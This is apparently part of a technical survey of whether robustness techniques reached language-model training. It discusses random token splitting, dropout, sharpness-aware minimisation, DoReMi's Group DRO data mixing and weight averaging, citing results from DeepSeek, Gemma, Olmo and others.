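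The table concerns changes to a model's inputs and internal signals. Weight averaging, data reweighting and sharpness-aware minimisation raise separate questions.

### DeepSeek's random token splits

A tokenizer converts raw text into the tokens a language model takes as input, usually by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters or bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges, which is learned from how often pieces occur together. The same text therefore always yields the same tokens.

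This regularity can cause errors where a prompt ends. DeepSeek-V3, the previous generation, has tokens that combine a punctuation mark with the line break after it. If a colon followed by a line break nearly always appears as one token in training, a separate colon token appears almost only where the text continues on the same line. The model then learns that a line break is unlikely after a separate colon token, which is wrong when a user's prompt ends in a colon and the answer should begin on a new line.

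DeepSeek addressed this by randomly splitting some of these combined tokens during training, so that a colon followed by a line break also appears as two tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps this splitting. The pretraining section reports neither the share of tokens split nor an ablation, so the effect of the splitting on general capability is unknown.

Two older methods do something similar to all words. Taku Kudo introduced subword regularisation in 2018 for machine translation, hoping that varying how words split would act as a kind of noise and make translation models more robust. The method assigns each possible way $s$ of splitting a text $X$ a probability based on how common its pieces are, and draws a new split each time. For a language model with parameters $\theta$, the objective becomes

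$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(s\mid X)}\big[\log p_\theta(s)\big].$$

BPE-dropout, from 2020, does the same with an ordinary BPE tokenizer by randomly skipping some merges. Suppose the last merge that builds "lower" joins "low" and "er". The model usually receives the single token "lower", but receives "low" and "er" if the tokenizer skips that merge. If the tokenizer also skips the merge of "l" and "o", the model receives "l", "o", "w" and "er". The word and its meaning stay the same, so this is one of the few ways to alter text slightly without risking a wrong label.

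Subword regularisation counts as robustness-derived, since robustness was a stated aim. DeepSeek's token splitting is harder to classify. It aims at robustness in a narrow sense, because prompts that end partway through a combined token are a small distribution shift between training and use. But it affects only a few kinds of token, and DeepSeek's engineers could easily have thought of it while debugging their tokenizer. Without evidence that they took the idea from Kudo's line of work, its resemblance to subword regularisation is a weak reason to credit robustness research.

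*Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) compares a model trained with BPE-dropout, the full version of the idea, to a specialist trained on one fixed way of splitting text. On that way of splitting, the BPE-dropout model's predictions were 1.40% worse. It did better when both models were restricted to a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, which cuts text into much smaller pieces. There it needed 1.93 bits to encode each byte of text, while the specialist needed 2.37. A developer who always uses the same tokenizer would mostly get the slightly worse predictions and seldom the benefit.

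According to *StochasTok* (2025), BPE-dropout also takes more computation than ordinary BPE and produces a different vocabulary, which makes it awkward to apply to a pretrained model. The paper calls plain BPE the de facto standard in leading language models. Like BPE-dropout, the paper's own method splits tokens at random, but it does so to teach models which letters their tokens contain. Random splitting can thus be used to improve robustness or capabilities, or to repair the tokenizer.

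Developers can also add this kind of robustness after pretraining. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model of about a billion parameters with BPE-dropout made it more accurate on unusual splits, including those chosen by an adversary, than ordinary fine-tuning did. More uniform random splitting did as well or better at comparable strengths. A company worried about such attacks can therefore fine-tune against them instead of accepting a loss throughout a far more expensive pretraining run.

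### Stability measures and robustness

Most recipes include several techniques that limit how large certain values inside the network can grow. These make training robust in the everyday sense, but they address numerical problems during training rather than hostile, damaged or unfamiliar inputs.

Gradient clipping is the simplest. *K2-Horizon* gives a limit of 1.0, so the program replaces a gradient $g$ with

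$$g\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{1}{\|g\|}\right).$$

A gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 but keeps its direction, which prevents one strange batch from changing the parameters too much. The model still trains on the unaltered batch.

Z-loss deals with the scores, or logits, that a model gives to possible next tokens. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop the logits drifting upwards together until rounding errors matter. Z-loss adds a small penalty,

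$$\lambda\,(\ln Z)^2,\qquad Z=\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

where $z_j$ are the logits and $\lambda$ is a small weight. The penalty is lowest when $Z$ is 1, which pins down the common level of the logits.

Query-key normalisation, which Gemma 4 and Olmo 3 use, has a related purpose inside the attention layers. These layers calculate how much one token draws on another by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key. If both vectors grow during training, one token can take nearly all the attention and the gradients become erratic. Normalising the vectors before multiplying them fixes their lengths, apart from a learned rescaling. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes another remedy for unstable training, QK-Clip, which clips weights. The paper reports that Moonshot used it to train the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

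DeepSeek traced its own loss spikes to extreme values in the layers that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. Clamping one component of the activations to between −10 and 10 removed the extreme values without hurting performance. DeepSeek judged the fix by whether the loss stopped spiking rather than by accuracy on altered inputs, the measure a robustness researcher would have used.

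One part of DeepSeek-V4 comes closer to robustness research in its mathematics. The model passes signals between layers according to

$$X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_l\,\mathcal{F}_l(A_lX_l),$$

where $X_l$ is the signal entering layer $l$, $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the layer's own computation, and $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ are learned mappings. DeepSeek constrains $B_l$ so that its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, is at most 1. If something changes the incoming signal by $\delta$, then

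$$\|B_l(X_l+\delta)-B_lX_l\|\le\|\delta\|.$$

Some defences against adversarial examples limit every layer in this way, so that a small change to the input causes only a small change in the output. DeepSeek's constraint does not guarantee this, because $\mathcal{F}_l$ can still magnify the change. DeepSeek introduced the constraint because an earlier version without it often became unstable with many layers. By the standard used for sharpness-aware minimisation, the constraint is connected to robustness only in its mathematical form.

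Quantisation-aware training prepares a model to be stored with coarsely rounded weights. Gemma 4 and Kimi K3 both use it, Kimi K3 from fine-tuning onwards. It makes a model tolerate small errors in its parameters, but the aim is to save memory and computation.

### One pass leaves little to regularise

Modern pretraining seldom repeats examples enough for a model to memorise them, so a regulariser has little memorisation to prevent. DeepSeek's corpus has more than 32 trillion tokens, and the company trained its two models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, so each model went through the corpus about once on average. Some documents may still appear in the corpus several times.

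Dropout provides the cleanest test of this explanation because it needs almost no extra computation. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012 to reduce overfitting, randomly switching off half of a network's signals at each training step. It didn't come from robustness research, but its use shows how much room pretraining recipes leave for regularisers in general. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 later used a dropout rate of 10%, but Meta's report on the first LLaMA models doesn't mention dropout.

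In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether developers were right to abandon dropout. They trained BERT-base on 10 billion tokens of web text, and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) on a large mixed dataset. They compared dropout rates of 0%, 10% and 30%, and tried switching dropout off after the first 35% of training.

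The models without dropout did best on every measure. They predicted unseen text better, and the Pythia models more often assigned a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. BERT without dropout also scored higher on questions about a passage and marginally higher on MNLI. Higher dropout rates hurt performance more. Liu and colleagues still used dropout when fine-tuning BERT for question answering, because the model went through those examples more than once.

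These models were small, and overfitting tends to grow with the number of parameters, so a model a thousand times larger might benefit from a little dropout even in a single pass over the data. Still, the results agree with what large developers do, and they weaken the case for adversarial training in pretraining. Dropout hurt these models even though it adds almost no compute, so adversarial training, which needs extra passes through the model, would need some benefit beyond regularisation to justify its use.

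The extra passes add a lot of computation at this scale. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as 3 forward passes. A one-step attack that mildly perturbs the embeddings adds about 2 more, since it can skip the gradients for the parameters. With the computation DeepSeek used to train on 33 trillion tokens, it could have trained on about 20 trillion this way.

DeepSeek limited even a much smaller overhead, which suggests how it would view that trade. One of its remedies for loss spikes, Anticipatory Routing, chooses experts for each token using slightly older parameters and slows training by about 20% while active. DeepSeek's software turns it on only after a spike and later turns it off again, which makes the added training time over the whole run negligible.

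ALUM beat ordinary BERT pretraining at equal training time, but the time it spent on attacks would otherwise have gone to repeating old text. DeepSeek would have had to take that time from training on text the model had never seen.

### What changes when text repeats

The calculation above changes if a developer runs short of new text. With 5 trillion good tokens and enough computation to process 25 trillion, a developer could go through the text five times in ordinary training, or three times with a one-step attack. The two lost passes would have taught the model much less than two passes over new text. Each repetition also makes overfitting more likely, so a regulariser becomes more useful.

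Some evidence from small models fits this. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) tests BPE-dropout on BERT-like encoder models with very limited data. Using it in both pretraining and fine-tuning typically gave better results than using it only in fine-tuning or not at all. Adversarial training likewise gave image models larger gains on small datasets. Neither result shows what would happen to a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters on its fifth pass through a huge corpus. Training a small model on little text and training a large one for many passes can both lead to overfitting, but the best remedy may differ.

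Developers can also rewrite high-quality text to get more out of it, and *Kimi K2* describes generating synthetic data for this purpose. As in image augmentation, the model is trained on the same content in a new form. Developers seem to have adopted the method to use text efficiently, with no link to robustness research. It requires no additional passes for each training example, though generating the text takes compute. Training on generated text also risks model collapse, in which models deteriorate by learning from the output of other models. DeepSeek filters mass-generated and templated pages out of its web data to reduce this risk.

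A shortage of text would probably lead developers to bring back regularisers that need little computation, such as dropout or random token splits, before computed attacks. Random noise had already displaced those attacks in fine-tuning, where the extra computation mattered far less. A direct test would train the same model for many passes over a fixed corpus with each method, including rewritten text, using equal computation for each. If a one-step attack still performed best, the extra computation would be a much weaker argument against such attacks.

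### How much an omission proves

If a report doesn't mention a method, the omission is stronger evidence that the developer didn't use it when the report is thorough. Suppose, for illustration, that we initially gave a 10% chance that a developer used adversarial training in pretraining. If a developer that used it would report it 90% of the time, the omission lowers the chance to about 1%. If the developer would report it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%. *DeepSeek-V4* is closer to the first case, although it refers to DeepSeek-V3 for details it does not specify. *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, which has only a few paragraphs on pretraining, is closer to the second.

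Published training code makes the check much more reliable. Anyone can look up the dropout rate in a configuration file, or see whether the training loop computes gradients for the embeddings and then changes them. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes open-weight releases, such as Qwen and Gemma, from open-recipe releases, which aim to provide enough data, code and settings for others to study and repeat the training. *Olmo 3* (2025) accompanies an open-recipe release that includes every training stage, checkpoint and data point. Nvidia promised in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) to release its training software, recipes and all the data it has the right to redistribute.

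Such releases are the exception. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 yes-or-no criteria on pretraining. The criteria come from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose.

| Type of release | Number | Average score out of 24 | Range | Releases with training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
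| Open weights | 27 | 5.19 | 1–10 | 0 |
| Open source or reproducible | 14 | 16.07 | 14–18 | 14 |

The gap in scores is partly a result of the grouping, because access to code and data helped determine which group a release was in. The last column is more relevant here because 27 of the 41 releases, including those from DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma, have no training code that outsiders can check to confirm that a method is absent.

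Newer releases are not reliably more open. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. DeepSeek's score went from 6 to 3 over six releases, and Gemma's from 5 to 4 over three. Olmo's rose from 15 to 17 and stayed there.

These scores are a rough guide to whether a report would mention a regulariser. Fifteen of the 24 criteria concern data and only three concern training methods, so a report can score badly and still list its optimiser settings in detail, as DeepSeek's reports do. Islam and Zaman also warn that a zero means only that the documents did not disclose enough to meet the criterion, not that the developer did not do something.

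The audit covers no closed models, for which there is far less to check. Islam and Zaman cite an earlier study of OpenAI's documentation for its GPT models, which found that the documentation had become clearer about limitations and uses but more opaque about development. DeepSeek estimated that V4's reasoning trailed that of the leading closed models by three to six months, so even its unusually detailed report describes a model somewhat behind the frontier.

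Closed laboratories probably also leave adversarial training out of pretraining, because they have the same reason to prefer fresh text to repeated passes over the same text. However, a laboratory with more computation may run short of good text sooner, and a regulariser would then be more useful to it than to the developers who publish their recipes.

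## Did worst-case optimisation over weights or data groups reach large-scale training?

Two methods apply the min-max form of adversarial training to weights or data groups instead of inputs. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model to perform well under the worst small change to its weights. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains it to do well on whichever group of examples it does worst on.

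SAM helped set an ImageNet record in 2021, but it made language-model pretraining slightly worse. Group DRO led to DoReMi, a method for choosing how much pretraining data to take from each source, which reportedly sped up training 2.6 times. The large developers known to have described how they chose these proportions used other methods.

### A step uphill before each step down

Training moves a network's weights towards a point where the loss is low. Researchers call this point a sharp minimum if the loss rises steeply around it and a flat minimum if the loss rises slowly. Networks in flat minima tend to do better on new data. One intuition is that new data shifts the loss surface slightly, which raises the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

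SAM, which Foret and colleagues introduced at Google in 2020, tries to lower the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights $w$. Finding that highest loss exactly would take too much computation, so each update approximates it in two lines:

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|_2}$$

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon)$$

The first line takes a step of length $\rho$ uphill. The second computes the gradient there and uses it, with learning rate $\eta$, to move the original weights downhill.

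Suppose a model has one weight and $\rho=0.05$. In a narrow valley with loss $5w^2$, the gradient at $w=0.1$ is 1, and the gradient after the uphill step is 1.5. In a wide valley with loss $0.5w^2$, the gradient at $w=1$ is also 1, but after the uphill step it is 1.05. SAM therefore uses a larger gradient where the curvature is higher, even when the ordinary gradients are equal.

Each update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. To compensate, Foret and colleagues also ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs. The table compares their ImageNet error rates for the two methods at about the same computation.

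| Network | SAM, 100 epochs | Ordinary, 200 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs | Ordinary, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.2% | 20.3% | 18.5% | 20.9% |

SAM did better in five of the six comparisons. Its lead in the longer runs is partly due to overfitting in ordinary training. Between 200 and 400 epochs, ResNet-101's error rose by 1.4 points with ordinary training but kept falling with SAM.

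### SAM in large vision models

DeepMind soon tried SAM on its NFNets, a family of image classifiers without batch normalisation (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021, *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*). The team left SAM out of its standard training procedure because SAM doubles training time. They used it only for their two largest ImageNet models, with a modification that reduced the extra time to 20–40%.

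SAM raised the accuracy of NFNet-F5 slightly, from 86.0% to 86.3%, but the higher figure comes from a single run, while the figure without SAM is an average of three. By comparison, adding Mixup, RandAugment and CutMix improved the smaller NFNet-F3 by 3.0 points. With SAM, the larger F6 reached 86.5%, then a record for training on ImageNet alone, but Brock and colleagues report no F6 result without SAM.

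SAM helped vision transformers far more than ResNets. In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) found that vision transformers settle in much sharper minima than ResNets. With only basic image preprocessing, SAM raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.3 points for ViT-B/16 and 0.8 points for ResNet-152. Chen, Hsieh and Gong also trained ViT-B/16 on parts of ImageNet, with and without Mixup and RandAugment.

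| Share of ImageNet used | Ordinary training | SAM | Gain from SAM | Gain from SAM when both runs use augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 32.8% | 46.1% | 13.3 points | 7.2 points |
| One quarter | 52.4% | 66.8% | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| One half | 64.9% | 75.4% | 10.5 | 2.7 |
| All | 74.6% | 79.9% | 5.3 | 1.9 |

When Chen and colleagues used SAM to pretrain the same network on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, the network gained only 1.4 points. They list this shrinking benefit as a limitation. Augmentation alone reached 79.6% on the full ImageNet set, almost the same accuracy as SAM, without needing a second gradient. This helps explain why DeiT and its successors relied on augmentation.

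Researchers have tried to reduce SAM's computation. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) describes vision transformers as one of SAM's most important applications and introduces a faster variant with similar accuracy. In vision, SAM's use extended to the transformers that Chen and colleagues released publicly and to a record-setting classifier. However, DeepMind treated SAM as optional even for the NFNets.

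### Why SAM's link to robustness is only formal

SAM makes models more robust to corrupted images and wrong training labels. It raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C from 46.6% to 56.5%, nearly twice its gain on clean photographs. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 26.2% with ordinary training and 77.9% with SAM.

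These are side benefits. Foret and colleagues started from a mathematical bound on the loss a model will have on ordinary new data:

$$L_{\text{new}}(w)\le\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}L_{\text{train}}(w+\epsilon)+h\!\left(\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2\right).$$

Under some technical conditions, the bound holds with high probability over the choice of training data. The function $h$ grows with the size of the weights. SAM lowers the first term on the right and uses ordinary weight decay in place of the second. Foret and colleagues trace the search for flat minima to 1995 work by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, long before anyone trained networks against adversarial images.

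Robustness researchers published a similar method six months before SAM, in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). Foret and colleagues do not mention it in their discussion of related work. They say the closest paper to theirs is perhaps a concurrent one on random and adversarial corruption, but that SAM has a different basis. I think SAM would have appeared at about the same time without any robustness research, so its only link to that research is a shared mathematical form, and its accuracy gains shouldn't count as capability spillover.

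### SAM made language-model pretraining worse

Early results on language were good. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (Bahri, Mobahi and Tay, 2021) reported gains on GLUE, SuperGLUE and several question-answering tests. The gains were largest on tasks with little training data, as they had been with adversarial training of word embeddings.

SAM's results were different in pretraining. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) compared SAM with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. They trained models of four sizes on web text, using more text for larger models, and measured the loss on unseen text.

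| Parameters | AdamW | SAM | Modified SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.63 |
| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| 118 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | Training failed | 2.61 |

SAM did slightly worse than AdamW at every model size where training succeeded, even though it used twice the computation. In shorter runs, Singh and colleagues got the largest model to train by gradually increasing the perturbation, but SAM then only matched AdamW. Hossein Mobahi, who helped invent SAM, also worked on this study, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain SAM's poor results.

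Singh and colleagues' explanation is that a language model can make its loss surface look flatter just by becoming overconfident. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between the model's raw scores for them is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the model gives each token 50%, and about 0.01 when it gives one of them 99%, whether or not that token is correct. In image models, this effect and a real smoothing of the network's behaviour contributed about equally to SAM's push towards flatness, but in language models overconfidence contributed most.

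The modified version in the table removes most of that effect and beats AdamW, but it still needs two gradients per step. For the largest model, it lowered the loss by 0.02 at about twice the computation. The largest AdamW model had about ten times the parameters and ten times the training text of the second largest, and its loss was 0.49 lower, or roughly 0.07 for each doubling of computation. Each further doubling lowers the loss by less, but a developer with extra computation would probably still gain more from training a bigger model on more text than from using the modified version.

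### A better use late in training

SAM may be more useful for protecting what a model has already learned. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained small models with SAM and with AdamW, then fine-tuned both on new material. Fine-tuning usually makes a model forget part of its pretraining. If it moves the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on pretraining text rises by roughly

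$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A flatter minimum means less forgetting for the same movement.

Before fine-tuning, the SAM models were no better than the AdamW models, and sometimes worse. But when Watts and colleagues fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on computer code, the SAM model's loss on pretraining text rose by 0.1 and the AdamW model's by 0.5, at equal performance on the code. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining text, whereas its accuracy gains in vision had shrunk with more data.

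They then took OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with SAM. Compared with the standard recipe for this stage, SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after rounding the weights to 4 bits. SAM doubles the computation for those 50 billion tokens, but they are only about 1.2% of the total, so it adds about 1.2% to the computation for the whole run.

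Computation is therefore a weak reason to reject SAM at this stage. But in the small models, Watts and colleagues also reduced forgetting by raising the peak learning rate or shortening its decay at the end of training. Neither change requires a second gradient, though both can slightly harm the base model. Before adopting SAM, a developer would want to see it compared with these simpler changes on a much larger model.

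Watts and colleagues describe AdamW as the standard recipe for Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Llama 3. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists Adam and a variant of it among the most widely used optimisers for leading language models, including GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3. Engineers can apply SAM on top of AdamW, so naming AdamW doesn't rule out SAM, but a detailed report would probably mention a change that doubles the computation per step.

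Researchers have begun to try SAM in post-training as well, but for language models it remains a research method. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applied it to direct preference optimisation, a post-training method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which appeared seven months later, applied SAM to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and wrongly described this as the first use of SAM in language-model post-training.

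### From worst-off groups to pretraining data

Group DRO has a much clearer origin in robustness research. A model can have a good average while failing one group badly, like the land-use classifier that was far less accurate in Africa than in the Americas. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) trains networks to minimise the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

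where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. This protects against any change in the proportions of the groups, because the worst possible mixture consists entirely of the worst-off group.

Large networks can fit almost every training example in every group, so a low worst-group loss in training does not guarantee a low one in testing. Minimising worst-group loss therefore needs strong regularisation.

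Xie, Pham and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford used Group DRO in *DoReMi* (2023) to decide how much of each kind of text to train a language model on. They first trained a small reference model in the ordinary way, then a proxy model of the same size with Group DRO, treating each source of text, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, as a group. Finally, they trained a much larger model in the ordinary way, using the proportions from the proxy run.

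The second stage compares excess losses, meaning how far the proxy's loss on a domain exceeds the reference model's. Raw losses would favour text that is inherently hard to predict, however much a model trained on it. If domain $i$ has weight $\alpha_i$ and excess loss $\lambda_i$, the program updates the weights by

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\frac{\alpha_i\,e^{\eta\lambda_i}}{\sum_j\alpha_j\,e^{\eta\lambda_j}}.$$

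Suppose three domains start with weights of one third each, their excess losses are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the step size $\eta$ is 1. The numerators are $\tfrac13e^{0.4}\approx0.497$ for the first domain and $\tfrac13e^{0.1}\approx0.368$ for each of the others. Dividing by their sum of 1.234 gives weights of about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The program also mixes in a tiny share of equal weights, which keeps every domain's weight above a small minimum.

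The first domain now counts for more in the proxy's training loss, so the proxy's excess loss there should fall. If the excess losses stayed the same, the first domain would have about 90% of the weight after ten updates. Because the weights can change this quickly, DoReMi uses their average over the whole run.

Xie and colleagues keep these averages and discard the robustly trained proxy. At a billion parameters, the proxy was a worse language model than one trained normally on the default proportions. DoReMi's purpose is to train a generally better model with less computation, but it still counts as robustness-derived because it builds directly on Group DRO.

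### Did DoReMi's speed-up hold up?

Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. They used proxy and reference models with 280 million parameters to set each domain's share of the training data for a model with 8 billion. Web pages rose from 11% of the data to 61%, while arXiv papers fell from 11% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five tests was 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained on the default proportions, and it matched that model after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, the reported 2.6-fold speed-up.

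The two small models used 8% of the computation needed for the full large run. Including that, the large model matched the default model with about 45% of the default's computation, a net speed-up of about 2.2 times. The large model also predicted text better in all 22 domains, including those whose share of the training data had been cut. Xie and colleagues suggest that models need few examples of very easy or very unpredictable text, and that what they learn from the text in between carries over to other domains.

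However, the Pile's default proportions came from rules of thumb, so the comparison was not very demanding. A harder test used the dataset behind GLaM, an earlier Google language model, whose developers had already tuned the proportions on practical tasks. DoReMi did about as well as equal proportions after one round and roughly matched the tuned proportions after a second. Achieving this without using those tasks is impressive, but it gave Google no better model than its existing proportions did.

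The result also depends on the proxy. A proxy with a billion parameters produced a mixture dominated by a different collection of web text, and the large model trained on it lost most of the improvement in predicting text. It still reached the default's accuracy on the tests almost twice as fast. Xie and colleagues suspect that Group DRO works less well on larger proxies.

Later researchers had similar trouble. *Chameleon* (2025) cites two earlier papers as evidence that DoReMi's weights are unstable or difficult to reproduce. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the weights swing widely during training, and warns that the proxy may have to train on much of the corpus before the average weights settle. Better proportions do seem to help, but the 2.6-fold figure comes from one dataset with weak default proportions.

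### How developers choose their mixtures

The main alternative drops the worst case altogether. *CausalMix* (2026) describes RegMix, which trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a regression that predicts performance from the proportions. A developer then uses the mixture with the best prediction:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\hat f(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ lists the proportions and $\hat f$ is the predicted loss. The approach exists because, as *LinMix* (2026) points out, testing even one mixture at full size would take a complete pretraining run.

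With RegMix, a developer can optimise directly for whatever performance matters, whereas DoReMi optimises for the domain with the largest excess loss, which may be of little practical interest. RegMix's small runs are also independent, so one bad run does less damage than a bad proxy model would in DoReMi. However, RegMix assumes that one mixture suits the whole of training. *RegMix-D* (2026) got better results by letting the proportions change over time, with 128 small models instead of 512. That test used a one-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards.

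Scarce data in a domain limits all of these methods. If the best mixture needs far more mathematics than the corpus contains, the developer has to repeat the same data, and *LinMix* notes that the benefit fades after a few passes.

Xie and colleagues report that Google tuned the data proportions for GLaM and PaLM according to performance on practical tasks. Meta chose the mixture for Llama 3 by training small models on candidate mixtures and using scaling laws to predict a large model's performance. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI trained many small models and fitted regressions to the results, much as in RegMix. None of these four production models got its proportions from Group DRO.

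The DoReMi paper thanks members of Google's Bard team for discussions. This is the nearest sign of interest from a product team, but it is very weak evidence that Google used the method. Xie and colleagues released code and their proportions for the Pile, but they do not describe releasing the 8-billion-parameter model. On this evidence, DoReMi belongs at the lowest level of adoption, research papers only, even though it descends directly from robustness research.

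Other methods share part of Group DRO's aim by favouring domains that lag behind. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) describes one that gives more data during training to domains where the loss is falling slowly, without needing a separate proxy run.

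## How did weight averaging pass from distribution-shift research into language models?

Weight averaging combines several trained models into one by averaging their parameters. In 2021, researchers who wanted image classifiers to cope with distribution shift turned it into a fine-tuning method. Alexandre Ramé developed the idea further and then adapted it to language models at Google DeepMind, which used it to train Gemma 3. Developers also average language models during pretraining, but that practice comes from older research on optimisation.

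### Mixing a model with its earlier self

CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, can classify pictures by checking which category name fits best, without training on those categories ("zero-shot"). It was unusually good at recognising objects in sketches, sculptures and odd photographs. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet made it better at ordinary ImageNet photographs but worse at these unfamiliar images.

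Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, wanted to keep both strengths. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model as usual and then mixes the old parameters $\theta_0$ with the new ones $\theta_1$:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, a parameter that was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards becomes 0.4. The averaged model is the same size as the original, so it takes no extra computation to run. The table gives results for a large CLIP model. The last column is an average over five test sets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches.

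| Model | ImageNet | Average under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha=0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy under distribution shift by 4.8 points. WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned parameters with the original ones, recovered that loss and added 3.5 points, while slightly raising ImageNet accuracy. Compared with earlier work, it improved accuracy under distribution shift by 4 to 6 points and kept or improved ImageNet accuracy.

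WiSE-FT came directly from robustness research, and it also improved capabilities. With $\alpha=0.5$, it beat standard fine-tuning by 0.6 to 2.8 points on seven ordinary image datasets.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. Models trained with two different learning rates differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. A team that chose its settings by ImageNet accuracy could lose robustness without noticing, but averaging weights afterwards largely removed that risk.

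### Why the average of two networks can work

Averaging the parameters of two networks usually produces a network that works badly. If engineers train both from random starting points, the average does no better than guessing. One reason is that the two networks may use the same parameters for different purposes. For example, if a unit detects ears in one network and wheels in the other, the averaged unit may detect neither.

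Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network are different, because they start with the same division of labour and usually don't move far from it. Researchers have found that a straight line between two such copies often passes only through models with low error, a property called linear mode connectivity. Wortsman and colleagues observed something similar between CLIP and its fine-tuned version. On ImageNet and all five shifted test sets, accuracy along the line satisfied

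$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1\big)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_0)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_1).$$

For the model in the table, the right-hand side at the halfway point is 81.4% on ImageNet. The mixed model scored 86.8%, higher than either endpoint.

Averaging the two models may work because they make different mistakes. When the researchers fine-tuned only CLIP's last layer, the zero-shot model was more confident on most unfamiliar images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet photographs. In that case, averaging the parameters is equivalent to averaging the two models' outputs, so each model tends to prevail where it is stronger. The equivalence is not exact when every layer changes, and Wortsman and colleagues did not fully explain why averaging works.

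### Model soups shifted the aim towards accuracy

Eight of the eleven people who developed WiSE-FT also worked on the next step, *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). Engineers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. *Model soups* instead averaged the weights of the different versions.

"Model soups" tests several recipes for averaging the weights of 72 fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP model. The main recipe, the greedy soup, ranks the versions by accuracy on held-out images. It starts with the best one and tries adding each of the others to the average in turn, keeping an addition only if accuracy on those images doesn't fall.

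| Method | ImageNet | Average under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Average of all versions | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble (average of the outputs) | 81.19% | 50.77% |

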